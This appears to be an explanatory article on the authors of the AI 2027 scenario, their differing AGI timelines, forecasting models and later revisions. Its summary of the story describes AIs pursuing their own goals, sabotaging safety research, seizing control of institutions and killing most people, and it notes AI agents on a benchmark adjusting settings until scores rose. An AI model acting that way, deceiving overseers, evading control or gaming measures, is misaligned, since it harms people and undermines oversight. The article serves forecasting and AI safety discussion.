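# How the authors of AI 2027 disagree about AI timelines and the probability of doom

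## The authors, the scenario and what their forecasts measure

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about how artificial intelligence might overtake human ability. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025. It runs from the unreliable AI assistants of mid-2025 to systems that, by the end of 2027, far outperform people at every kind of mental work. The authors had different AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach given levels of ability), most of them longer than the story's, although many readers assumed from the title that they all expected these events by 2027. They also gave different probabilities that AI development will end in catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom). Comparing their published figures takes care because the figures refer to different events and are not all the same kind of number.

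### The authors

Kokotajlo is the lead author and directs the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like" that tried to describe the next five years of AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer), American limits on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. It also got things wrong. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, points out that the expected rise in AI-generated propaganda never came. Kokotajlo had meant the post to go beyond 2026. He told Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that he got as far as 2027 but deleted that chapter because AI was starting to automate its own development by then in the story, and he found the uncertainty overwhelming.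 He later worked at OpenAI and quit in 2024. When he left, the company told him to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose his stock options, and he refused. He then founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. He told Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level plot, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Towards the end, Lifland focused on the numerical supplements, and he co-wrote the two that matter most here. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI would take over coding, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how quickly superintelligence would follow.

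Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and previously wrote Slate Star Codex. The team asked him to help with the writing, and he did so as a part-time volunteer from October 2024. The scenario was a giant spreadsheet when he first read it, and he says he can't take credit for the forecast. Lifland told Filan that Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others, but rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging and was probably a very large part of its success. The group's July 2026 sequel, a policy scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes some of Alexander's writing but no longer lists him as a co-author, as he explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

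The project's regular updates give separate, quantified forecasts for two of the three best-known authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland. They give none for Alexander, whose views come from his essays and interviews.

### The story and its two endings

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on building AIs that are good at AI research. By early 2026 these AIs speed up its algorithmic progress by 50%. In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, narrowing the company's lead. By March AI can do all of OpenBrain's coding, and by August it is better than the best human researchers. Each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence arrives in December. Staff notice signs that the AIs have goals of their own and are sabotaging safety research. A departing employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government people votes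 on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain does not slow down. The AIs build successors that share their goals, take over the practical running of companies and governments, build up a robot economy, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, and the American AIs turn out to do what their makers want.

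Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote forward from the present without aiming for a particular outcome, and arrived at the race ending. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point. Including both endings therefore doesn't imply that they are equally likely. When Filan remarked that the authors considered the race ending more likely, Lifland did not dispute it. He said the team included the slowdown because they wanted to work out what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were.

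He also said the authors tried for a while to write a version of the happier branch in which a slowdown would still end well even if two or three extra months were not enough to solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals their developers intend). They couldn't make the geopolitics believable. Lifland agreed with Filan that, in the published version, humanity gets luckier than it should in several places.

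On the big questions, such as whether the AIs are misaligned and whether governments get involved, the authors tried to write down what they thought most likely. The smaller plot points are not strong predictions, because a story needs specific details and any one of them is improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AIs in the story end up with.

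### Why a date needs a milestone

The term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, causes much of the confusion about these forecasts. It loosely means an AI that can do almost everything a person can, but Kokotajlo and Lifland mostly forecast narrower milestones. The milestones below come from the April 2025 supplements and from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecasting model that replaced them in December 2025.

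| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story's race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Code as well as a company's best engineer and 30 times as fast, cheaply enough that 5% of the company's computing power runs 30 copies per human engineer | March 2027 |
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace the entire coding staff: a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | None (milestone dates from December 2025) |
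| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Fully automate AI research: match a company's whole research staff, working without AI, if every one of them were as skilled as its best researcher | August 2027, under a stricter definition |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None (milestone dates from December 2025) |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Do much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2027 |

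AC is an easier target than SC, so it should arrive earlier, although the authors defined it later. To reach AC, an AI that replaces a company's human programmers only has to be as productive as they are now without AI. To reach SC, it has to match a hypothetical workforce in which every programmer is as good as the best one, works 30 times as fast and has 30 copies. The two are easy to confuse. Filan, who was then working at an organisation that measures AI progress, at first got them the wrong way round when Lifland explained the difference.

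The April 2025 definition of SAR also included the requirement of 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, but in December the authors dropped that requirement and kept the name. An SAR date from the original scenario therefore refers to a different achievement than one from 2026.

TED-AI comes closest to what most people mean by AGI, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) confirms that Kokotajlo and Lifland mean TED-AI when they chart their AGI forecasts. In the model, an AI qualifies as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. To qualify as ASI, its lead over the best human in those jobs must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional.

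The time between these milestones depends on how much AI speeds up its own development during takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help or additional chips. Their median estimates in April 2025 were about 4 years from SC to SAR (leaving aside a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR), 19 years from SAR to an intermediate stage they called a superintelligent AI researcher, and 95 years from there to ASI, which adds up to more than a century. They then estimated that AI would multiply the pace of software research by 5 at the SC stage, by 25 at SAR and by 250 at the intermediate stage, which reduced the total to about a year.

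If those multipliers are wrong, getting from SC to ASI could take much longer than a year. Assuming an SC in March 2027, their simulation gave a median of April 2028 for ASI, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Two people could therefore agree on the month SC arrives and still be decades apart on ASI. Someone who expects AC in 2029 and someone who expects TED-AI in 2031 may not disagree at all, because they are forecasting different milestones.

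Different milestones are easily mixed, even in the authors' own records. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland reconstructed Kokotajlo's AGI medians back to 2018. One early point is a guess based on Kokotajlo's answer to a question about human–machine parity on the forecasting site Metaculus, while a later one is his estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Both milestones are reasonable but imperfect stand-ins for TED-AI.

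The authors' forecast dates also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with nobody deliberately slowing it down. Until the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the authors had not settled whether they were forecasting this or what would actually happen. If a government halted AI development, that would not prove the current forecasts wrong.

### Mode and median

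A forecaster who says "2027" may mean the mode, the single most likely year, or the median, the date by which the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived. For AI milestones the two can be years apart. The following probabilities are invented, and belong to none of the authors. Suppose that someone at the start of 2026 forecasts the arrival of some milestone like this:

| Period | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
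|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 12% | 36% |
| 2029 | 9% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 22% (at most 6% in any one year) | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 13% (at most 2% in any one year) | 88% |
| After 2050, or never | 12% | 100% |

The most likely single year for the milestone is 2027 (the mode), at 16%. This forecaster gives a 24% chance that it arrives by the end of 2027, rising to 45% by the end of 2029 and 53% by the end of 2030. The median therefore falls in 2030, in about August if that year's probability is spread evenly.

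Statisticians call this shape right-skewed. The milestone can't arrive earlier than now, but it can arrive very late, so the probability is concentrated in the nearer years, with a long tail after them. There is also a more specific reason to expect that tail in AI forecasts. Lifland told Filan that spending on chips and the hiring of researchers can't keep growing at their present rates for many more years. If AI hasn't automated much research by the time that growth slows, each later year brings less progress than the early years did, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many years.

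A journalist who read "2027" in one article about this invented forecast and "2030" in another might report that the forecaster had pushed the date back by three years, even though the forecast hadn't changed. Something close to this happened in the winter of 2025–26, when, according to the AI Futures Project, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other outlets compared the authors' old modal year with newer median figures. The authors' medians had moved later, but by less than that comparison implied. The project accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In a note added to the scenario's website on 22 November 2025, the authors said that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

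### Model outputs and personal forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland each publish the output of a quantitative model and what they call an all-things-considered forecast. This forecast is what each of them believes after adjusting the model's output for whatever the model leaves out.

The models' forecasts depend on inputs that people choose. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of these inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One of its April 2025 models extended a trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. To turn that trend into a date for SC, the modeller must decide how long a horizon an SC needs. Lifland and Jurkovic, who both worked on the model, gave medians of 10 years and six weeks respectively for that horizon. A statement of what the model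 predicts is therefore incomplete unless it says whose inputs were used. The project's website displayed results with Lifland's inputs by default, and several newspapers reported them as Kokotajlo's view.

A model can produce two different headline dates from the same input estimates, depending on how the date is calculated. The usual method is to run the model thousands of times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its range, and take the median of the resulting dates. A quicker method is to run it once with every input set to its median. The two dates can differ, sometimes significantly, so the AI Futures Project lists them in separate columns.

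The personal adjustments can be large, and they don't always point the same way. In January 2026 Lifland's own median for AC was about a year and a half later than his model's, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. His own median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will automate chip production and the wider economy, which would speed up takeoff. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's intuition was that coding automation was nearer than his model's median, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong, so he kept that median and widened the range on both sides. The all-things-considered figures are the ones to compare when asking what the authors believe, though the model outputs are more useful for understanding their reasons.

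### What counts as doom

The field has no agreed definition of p(doom), whereas AC and TED-AI have written tests. "Doom" may mean only human extinction, or it may also include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI systems or to a small group of other people.

Whether the scenario's slowdown ending counts as doom depends on the definition. In that ending the AIs are aligned and humanity survives, but in Alexander's summary at the launch, power by default falls to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch. Someone who counts only extinction as doom would class this as survival. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), however, describe *AI 2027* as ending in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which makes both endings sound like disasters. In July 2026 Alexander likewise named "oligarchy or extinction" as the likely outcomes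 of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion.

A person's p(doom) also depends on which outcomes they count as doom and whether they assume superintelligent AI will be built. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, an overall 20% chance that it wipes out humanity in that time, and a further 15% chance that it leaves a small group permanently in charge. With these same beliefs, they could fairly give a p(doom) of 20% for extinction alone, 35% for either outcome, or 25% for extinction if superintelligence is built, since 20 is a quarter of 80.

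## The forecasts of April 2025 and the choice of 2027

When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In 2021 their medians had been about thirty years apart, and the gap narrowed only because Lifland moved his earlier.

### How the two medians converged

Lifland reconstructed both histories for the AI Futures Project from old posts, survey answers and forecasts on Metaculus.

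| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029 early in the year, 2027 by December | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |

The steepest drop in Kokotajlo's forecasts, from 2050 to 2030 within a year, may be partly an artefact of how the figures were derived. Lifland inferred the 2050 figure from Kokotajlo's 40% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The 2030 figure comes from Kokotajlo's remark that a different event, a "point of no return", was 50% likely by that year. The 2027 median is better supported, because he stated it repeatedly between late 2022 and January 2025.

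Lifland told Filan that in early 2024 Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to work through a task of many steps, notice mistakes and change approach when something fails. Companies had not yet put much training into this, so perhaps a few more factors of ten of training would be enough. Kokotajlo also couldn't find a benchmark on which AI would still be short of the top score after 2027 if the trend continued. In February 2025 he moved his forecast to 2028, mainly citing the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Jurkovic had been developing. He added that events such as the slowdown in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) had probably shaped his intuitions already.

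In 2021 Lifland roughly shared the view of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%. Lifland suspected that people who go into AI safety are disposed to expect AI soon, so he discounted their forecasts. In 2022 AI did much better than he had predicted on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and he moved his median ten years earlier. He doesn't remember all his reasons for the later changes, but he thinks he moved to 2035 at least partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. In December 2024 he moved again because early versions of his timelines model gave earlier dates than he had expected, and because AI scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

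The two men had therefore influenced each other by April 2025, partly through the same model. Their dates are within three years of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the dates independently.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The model had two versions, and both forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder (SC) rather than AGI. Lifland and Jurkovic called the simpler one "time horizon extension". It extends the trend in AI time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 15 minutes. The date for SC depends on the time horizon an SC needs and how quickly AI will reach it.

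Much of the difference between Lifland's requirement of ten years and Jurkovic's of six weeks comes from how they interpreted METR's test, not from how hard they thought the job was. Lifland thought that an AI able to do real six-month projects could probably do a company's coding. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people METR timed were not the very best programmers and did not know the code. Jurkovic noticed that these people scored a time horizon of about 90 minutes on the test, so an AI might overtake human programmers long before its measured horizon reached several years.

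METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every three and a half months from 2024 onward, though the faster rate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would keep taking the same time (exponential growth), 45% that each would take 10% less time than the last (superexponential growth), and 10% that each would take 10% longer. Jurkovic gave the same possibilities 50%, 40% and 10%.

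Whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking changes the date by about three years. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each takes a little over 16 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that takes about six years, which leads to the spring of 2031. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about three years, which leads to the spring of 2028. With shrinking doubling times, infinitely many doublings would take 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the trend would pass any requirement, however long, by December 2028.

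The argument for superexponential growth is that a person who can handle a one-month project needs few new skills to handle a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two days may take more. Lifland told Filan that he thought growth probably should be superexponential, but he wasn't sure that the data supported this much and many people disagreed, so he gave exponential and superexponential growth similar weight. A good part of the case for 2027 therefore depended on whether growth would be superexponential, which he couldn't settle from the data.

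The full simulation also adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released, and accounts for AI speeding up research. With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027 and the most likely year was 2026. Both are earlier than the rough dates above, which leave out that speedup.

### Benchmarks and gaps

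Lifland put significantly more weight on the second version. It starts with RE-Bench, a benchmark that tests people and AI systems on the kinds of tasks engineers do at AI companies, such as making a training program run faster. The typical human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when only the best of several attempts counted. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, a score higher than about 95% of human attempts. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026.

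An AI with that score would still be some way from replacing a company's programmers, so the forecasters listed the remaining gaps and estimated how long each would take to close. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made their own estimates. The figures below are medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| What the AI would still have to master | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
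|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Adding up the medians gives roughly three and a half years for Lifland, under three for Jurkovic and more than six for FutureSearch. The FutureSearch forecasters expected AI to master month-long projects sooner than the other two did, but they were much more pessimistic about work where nobody supplies a test of success. They noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so about three times, and that some of the agents' success came from adjusting settings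 until the score went up. Real projects seldom offer such a score. Lifland partly shared this worry, since progress on easily graded tasks had repeatedly surprised him without changing the real world as much as he expected. His 80% interval for the time needed to close that gap ran from less than a month to almost four years.

The last step converts these months into calendar time. AI speeds up research as it closes the gaps, and Lifland estimates that an SC makes algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. Growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers slows in the late 2020s, which has the opposite effect. Lifland's median was December 2028, and 2027 was the most likely year. In December 2025, the authors disclosed that a programming error had exaggerated the speedup on the way to SC and shifted the median by about nine months.

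### Why Lifland's own forecast was later

Lifland and Jurkovic published three sets of SC dates. These are medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Forecast for SC, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension (model) | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps (model) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
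| All-things-considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All three personally forecast later dates than their models' medians. In the AI Futures Project's history of the forecasts, Lifland explained that he did so because his model might be conceptually muddled, use a poor framework or leave out important factors. He also gave some weight to other models and rules of thumb, which on the whole pointed to later dates. He then added a year to get from SC to AGI and arrived at 2031.

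That seems a sensible way to treat a model with so many guessed inputs, but it means neither version of the model produced Lifland's own forecast. The table also contains no forecast from Kokotajlo, although the story's dates were his.

### Why the story stayed in 2027

Kokotajlo explained the choice in the LessWrong discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* (2025). The team originally put AGI in 2027 because that was his median. They then worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months, and his median moved to 2028 because of the later modelling and new evidence. They considered moving everything a year later, but that would have been a lot of work and he didn't think it would change any of the implications. By then 2027 was his mode. He said they would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was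 implausible.

The timelines model was therefore mainly a check on a date the team had already chosen. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and contributed to the scenario, compared it to the quick estimate a blogger makes to check that an idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo thought the comparison undersold the model but was "somewhat accurate". A member of the team estimated that the work on the timelines model was about 5% of the work on the scenario. Another commenter said that most of the people outside AI research with whom they had discussed the scenario were extremely surprised to hear that the story hadn't come from the models.

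The team also had to choose whose dates to use. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors explained the choice in the comments on *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord's essay about planning when nobody knows how soon AI will transform the world. The story was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, and the co-author thought it better for one person to have the final say than to "design by committee". The others found 2027 plausible enough that they were happy to help. In hindsight, the co-author thought it would also have been reasonable to push for a date between their views.

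### What the authors said at the launch

On the scenario's front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their "best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They also described it as one of many possible futures and their task as impossible. In the first footnote, to "best guess", they wrote that they disagreed somewhat about timelines, that their median for AGI was somewhat later than the story, and that the story showed "something like our mode".

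Alexander was more direct in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, which he subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and that other team members, including himself, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. They also expected automation to go more slowly than in the story. He suggested that readers treat the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario".

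This phrase implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least as fast as in the story. Alexander's probability that AI leads to catastrophe is a separate number. Someone could think the story's pace 20% likely and still consider disaster much more or less likely than that, because a slower takeoff can also end badly and a fast one can end well.

The 20% figure is compatible with 2027 being the most likely year, since the most likely of many possible years can still have a modest probability. But the figure fits some members of the team better than others. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so he must have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at somewhat under half. Lifland, whose median was 2031, would have put it lower.

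The interview that Alexander and Kokotajlo gave to Patel at the launch was less clear than the footnote about whether the story showed a mode or a median. Alexander described the story as reaching AGI in 2027 and potentially superintelligence in 2028, and said they named it after 2027 because that is when AI starts to speed up its own development in earnest. He joked that the median outcome for a forecast like theirs was total humiliation. Kokotajlo said that the scenario was "trying to be sort of like our median guess" while discussing factors that could affect the pace of progress, and he stressed that it could be faster or slower than in the story.

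Patel also asked why they didn't start from a tiny probability, such as 0.01%, and demand extremely strong evidence before treating an intelligence explosion as the most likely outcome. Alexander replied that there is no neutral starting point. He argued that "nothing ever happens" is also a prediction, and a bad one so far, because it requires a long trend of AI progress to stop. He added that the Metaculus forecast, which was about 2050 in 2020, had come down to 2030, not far from the team's dates. These arguments are reasons to take the late 2020s seriously, but they don't favour 2027 over 2029 or 2031, and the authors' medians were spread over roughly those years.

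### The dispute over the title

The title *AI 2027* can lead people to read 2027 as the prediction, despite the footnotes. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* asked why the story wasn't called "AI 2031" and found the choice of the most likely year "a bit disingenuous". The same person worried that once 2027 had passed, many people would write the authors off and miss the point of the scenario. The co-author answered that using the mode, or most likely year, was fine as long as it lay roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. Another commenter compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone may expect a project to take six months but write a step-by-step plan that takes four, leaving two months for expected and unexpected delays. On this view, a detailed story will naturally move faster than its authors expect events to go.

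Lifland described a related problem to Filan. If some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always writes down the most likely outcome will never include one, and the story will be too normal. He thought the team probably should have included more surprises. Some of those surprises would presumably have been delays.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of superintelligence, complained on LessWrong that the title "AI 2027" would attract attention in the short term but lose the team credibility in 2027. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have picked another title if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. In a team survey, Kokotajlo's first choices had been "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". He now thought that only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been an improvement.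 Others defended the title. One argued that if AI was clearly transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody would hold the name against the authors, and that if it wasn't, "AI 2029" would have been no better.

Kokotajlo said in the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the difference between his mode and his median. In a separate exchange with Habryka, another participant argued that the public's focus on the timeline was unsurprising because it was so central to Alexander's presentation of the scenario. Lifland told Filan that the name had drawn more attention to the dates than the team expected. He thought this was good on balance because many readers came away believing that AGI could arrive soon, which was roughly the message, though some had fixed on 2027 exactly.

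The authors didn't put the explanation into the main text of the front page until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Two months later, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the business magazine *Inc.* wrote that an expert who had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027" was changing his timeline. The AI Futures Project objected that *The Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had also compared the old mode with newer figures and mistaken Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's.

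The authors replied that they had stated their uncertainty from the beginning and that the model's website identified the inputs as Lifland's. They also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's results by default.

The reply is convincing about the authors' honesty. The footnote and Alexander's post both date from the launch, so the authors did not invent the later medians to excuse a prediction that was going wrong. The reply is less convincing about the title, because most people who see the title won't read the footnote. The footnote was also vague. It used "somewhat longer" to describe a difference of one year for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland, and the timelines supplement it pointed to didn't include Kokotajlo's median. To make the right comparison in January 2026, a journalist would have had to find the old figure in a blog post, an interview or a tweet. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had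 moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller delay than readers would infer by starting from the title.

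## How the timelines moved from May 2025 to November 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later over the rest of 2025, then earlier again over most of 2026. The dates below are medians from their all-things-considered forecasts.

| Milestone and date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, summer 2025 | End of 2029 (August) | 2033 (July) |
| AGI, November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
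| AGI, January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI, April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| AC, December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| AC, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| AC, August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Throughout, Lifland expected AC about two years later than Kokotajlo did, and AGI roughly four years later.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published the critique that Mowshowitz discusses in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. titotal objected mainly to the assumption that time horizons would grow superexponentially, and thought Lifland and Jurkovic had offered little evidence for something that affected their forecast so much.

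Such a curve also reaches infinity on a date that hardly depends on how good AI is now. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an AI that starts with a horizon of 15 seconds reaches ten working years only about four months later than one that starts at 15 minutes. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's older measurements badly, and objected to how the model accounted for AI speeding up research before it could fully automate coding.

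The authors accepted part of this. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project's history of the forecasts attributes the change to corrections to the model and to "downlift", the finding that AI tools had made some experienced programmers slower. In December the authors conceded more about the early speedups, saying they hadn't realised that the old model implicitly assumed software progress never gets harder.

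They kept superexponential growth, arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the measured horizon must at some point become infinite. This implies that the trend will eventually bend upwards, but not that it is bending already. Kokotajlo leaned against reading the faster doublings since 2024 as the start of the bend. Other benchmarks had sped up too, and he thought the likelier cause was that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which they couldn't keep doing at the same pace. Switching to purely exponential growth, with his other inputs unchanged, moved his AC date five years later, to 2034.

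### Why the December 2025 model gave later dates

The AI Futures Model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. The model estimates when this will happen by extending METR's time-horizon trend, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research. In the second, AI improves at "research taste" until it matches the best human researcher. Research taste is the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without human help.

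Research taste matters so much because, once AI writes all the code, the company can implement experiments faster than its chips can run them. The main way to speed up is then to learn more from each experiment. Better taste alone accelerates progress only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, taste improves slightly too slowly, so each doubling of AI's speedup of research takes 20% longer than the last. But the inputs are very uncertain, and in 38% of simulations each doubling takes less time than the last.

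With Lifland's inputs at their medians, the date for SC moved from January 2027 in the old time-horizon model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to the new model's smaller speedups from AI before SC. New estimates of other inputs, slower projected growth in chips and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments account for about a year each. Only about 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the authors had expected. Most of the "delay" that newspapers reported in January 2026 therefore came from the authors correcting their model.

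Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August 2025, around the time of a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. In December, he put a very wide range around the new model's median, with a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

### What divides Kokotajlo and Lifland

Three months later, both men moved their timelines earlier. METR had revised its test, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an AC needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The AI Futures Project also cited Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,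 which was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029.

A reader of the April update asked why Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts differed. Lifland replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post. He took Kokotajlo's version of the model and replaced its inputs with his own, one at a time.

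| Input replaced | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Resulting date for AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | June 2028 |
| Current doubling time | 4 months | 4.5 months | October 2028 |
| Time horizon an AC needs | 1 year | 125 years | December 2029 |

Lifland's complete set of inputs gives November 2029, so these two account for practically the whole gap between their model dates.

A horizon of 125 years is so long partly because of how one counts the length of a project that many people work on in parallel. Lifland also thinks an AC must be more reliable than Kokotajlo thinks it must be. Kokotajlo further argues that an AC may only need a horizon long enough to reach "escape velocity", after which its horizon grows faster than the length of the tasks it faces. Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this argument.

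Going from one year to 125 years takes about seven doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would take 31 months, but in the model they take only 14 because the doublings keep getting faster. This acceleration, which titotal complained about, makes the forecast insensitive to an input on which the two men differ by a factor of 125. That insensitivity is reassuring only if growth is in fact superexponential.

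For the period after AC, Kokotajlo and Lifland differ most on how quickly research taste improves. The model represents this rate as a "slope", and in April Kokotajlo's median was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version increases the time between AC and ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years. By August, Lifland had raised his slope to 2.3 after seeing unpublished tests of AI research taste by P-Zero Research, while Kokotajlo had left his at 3.

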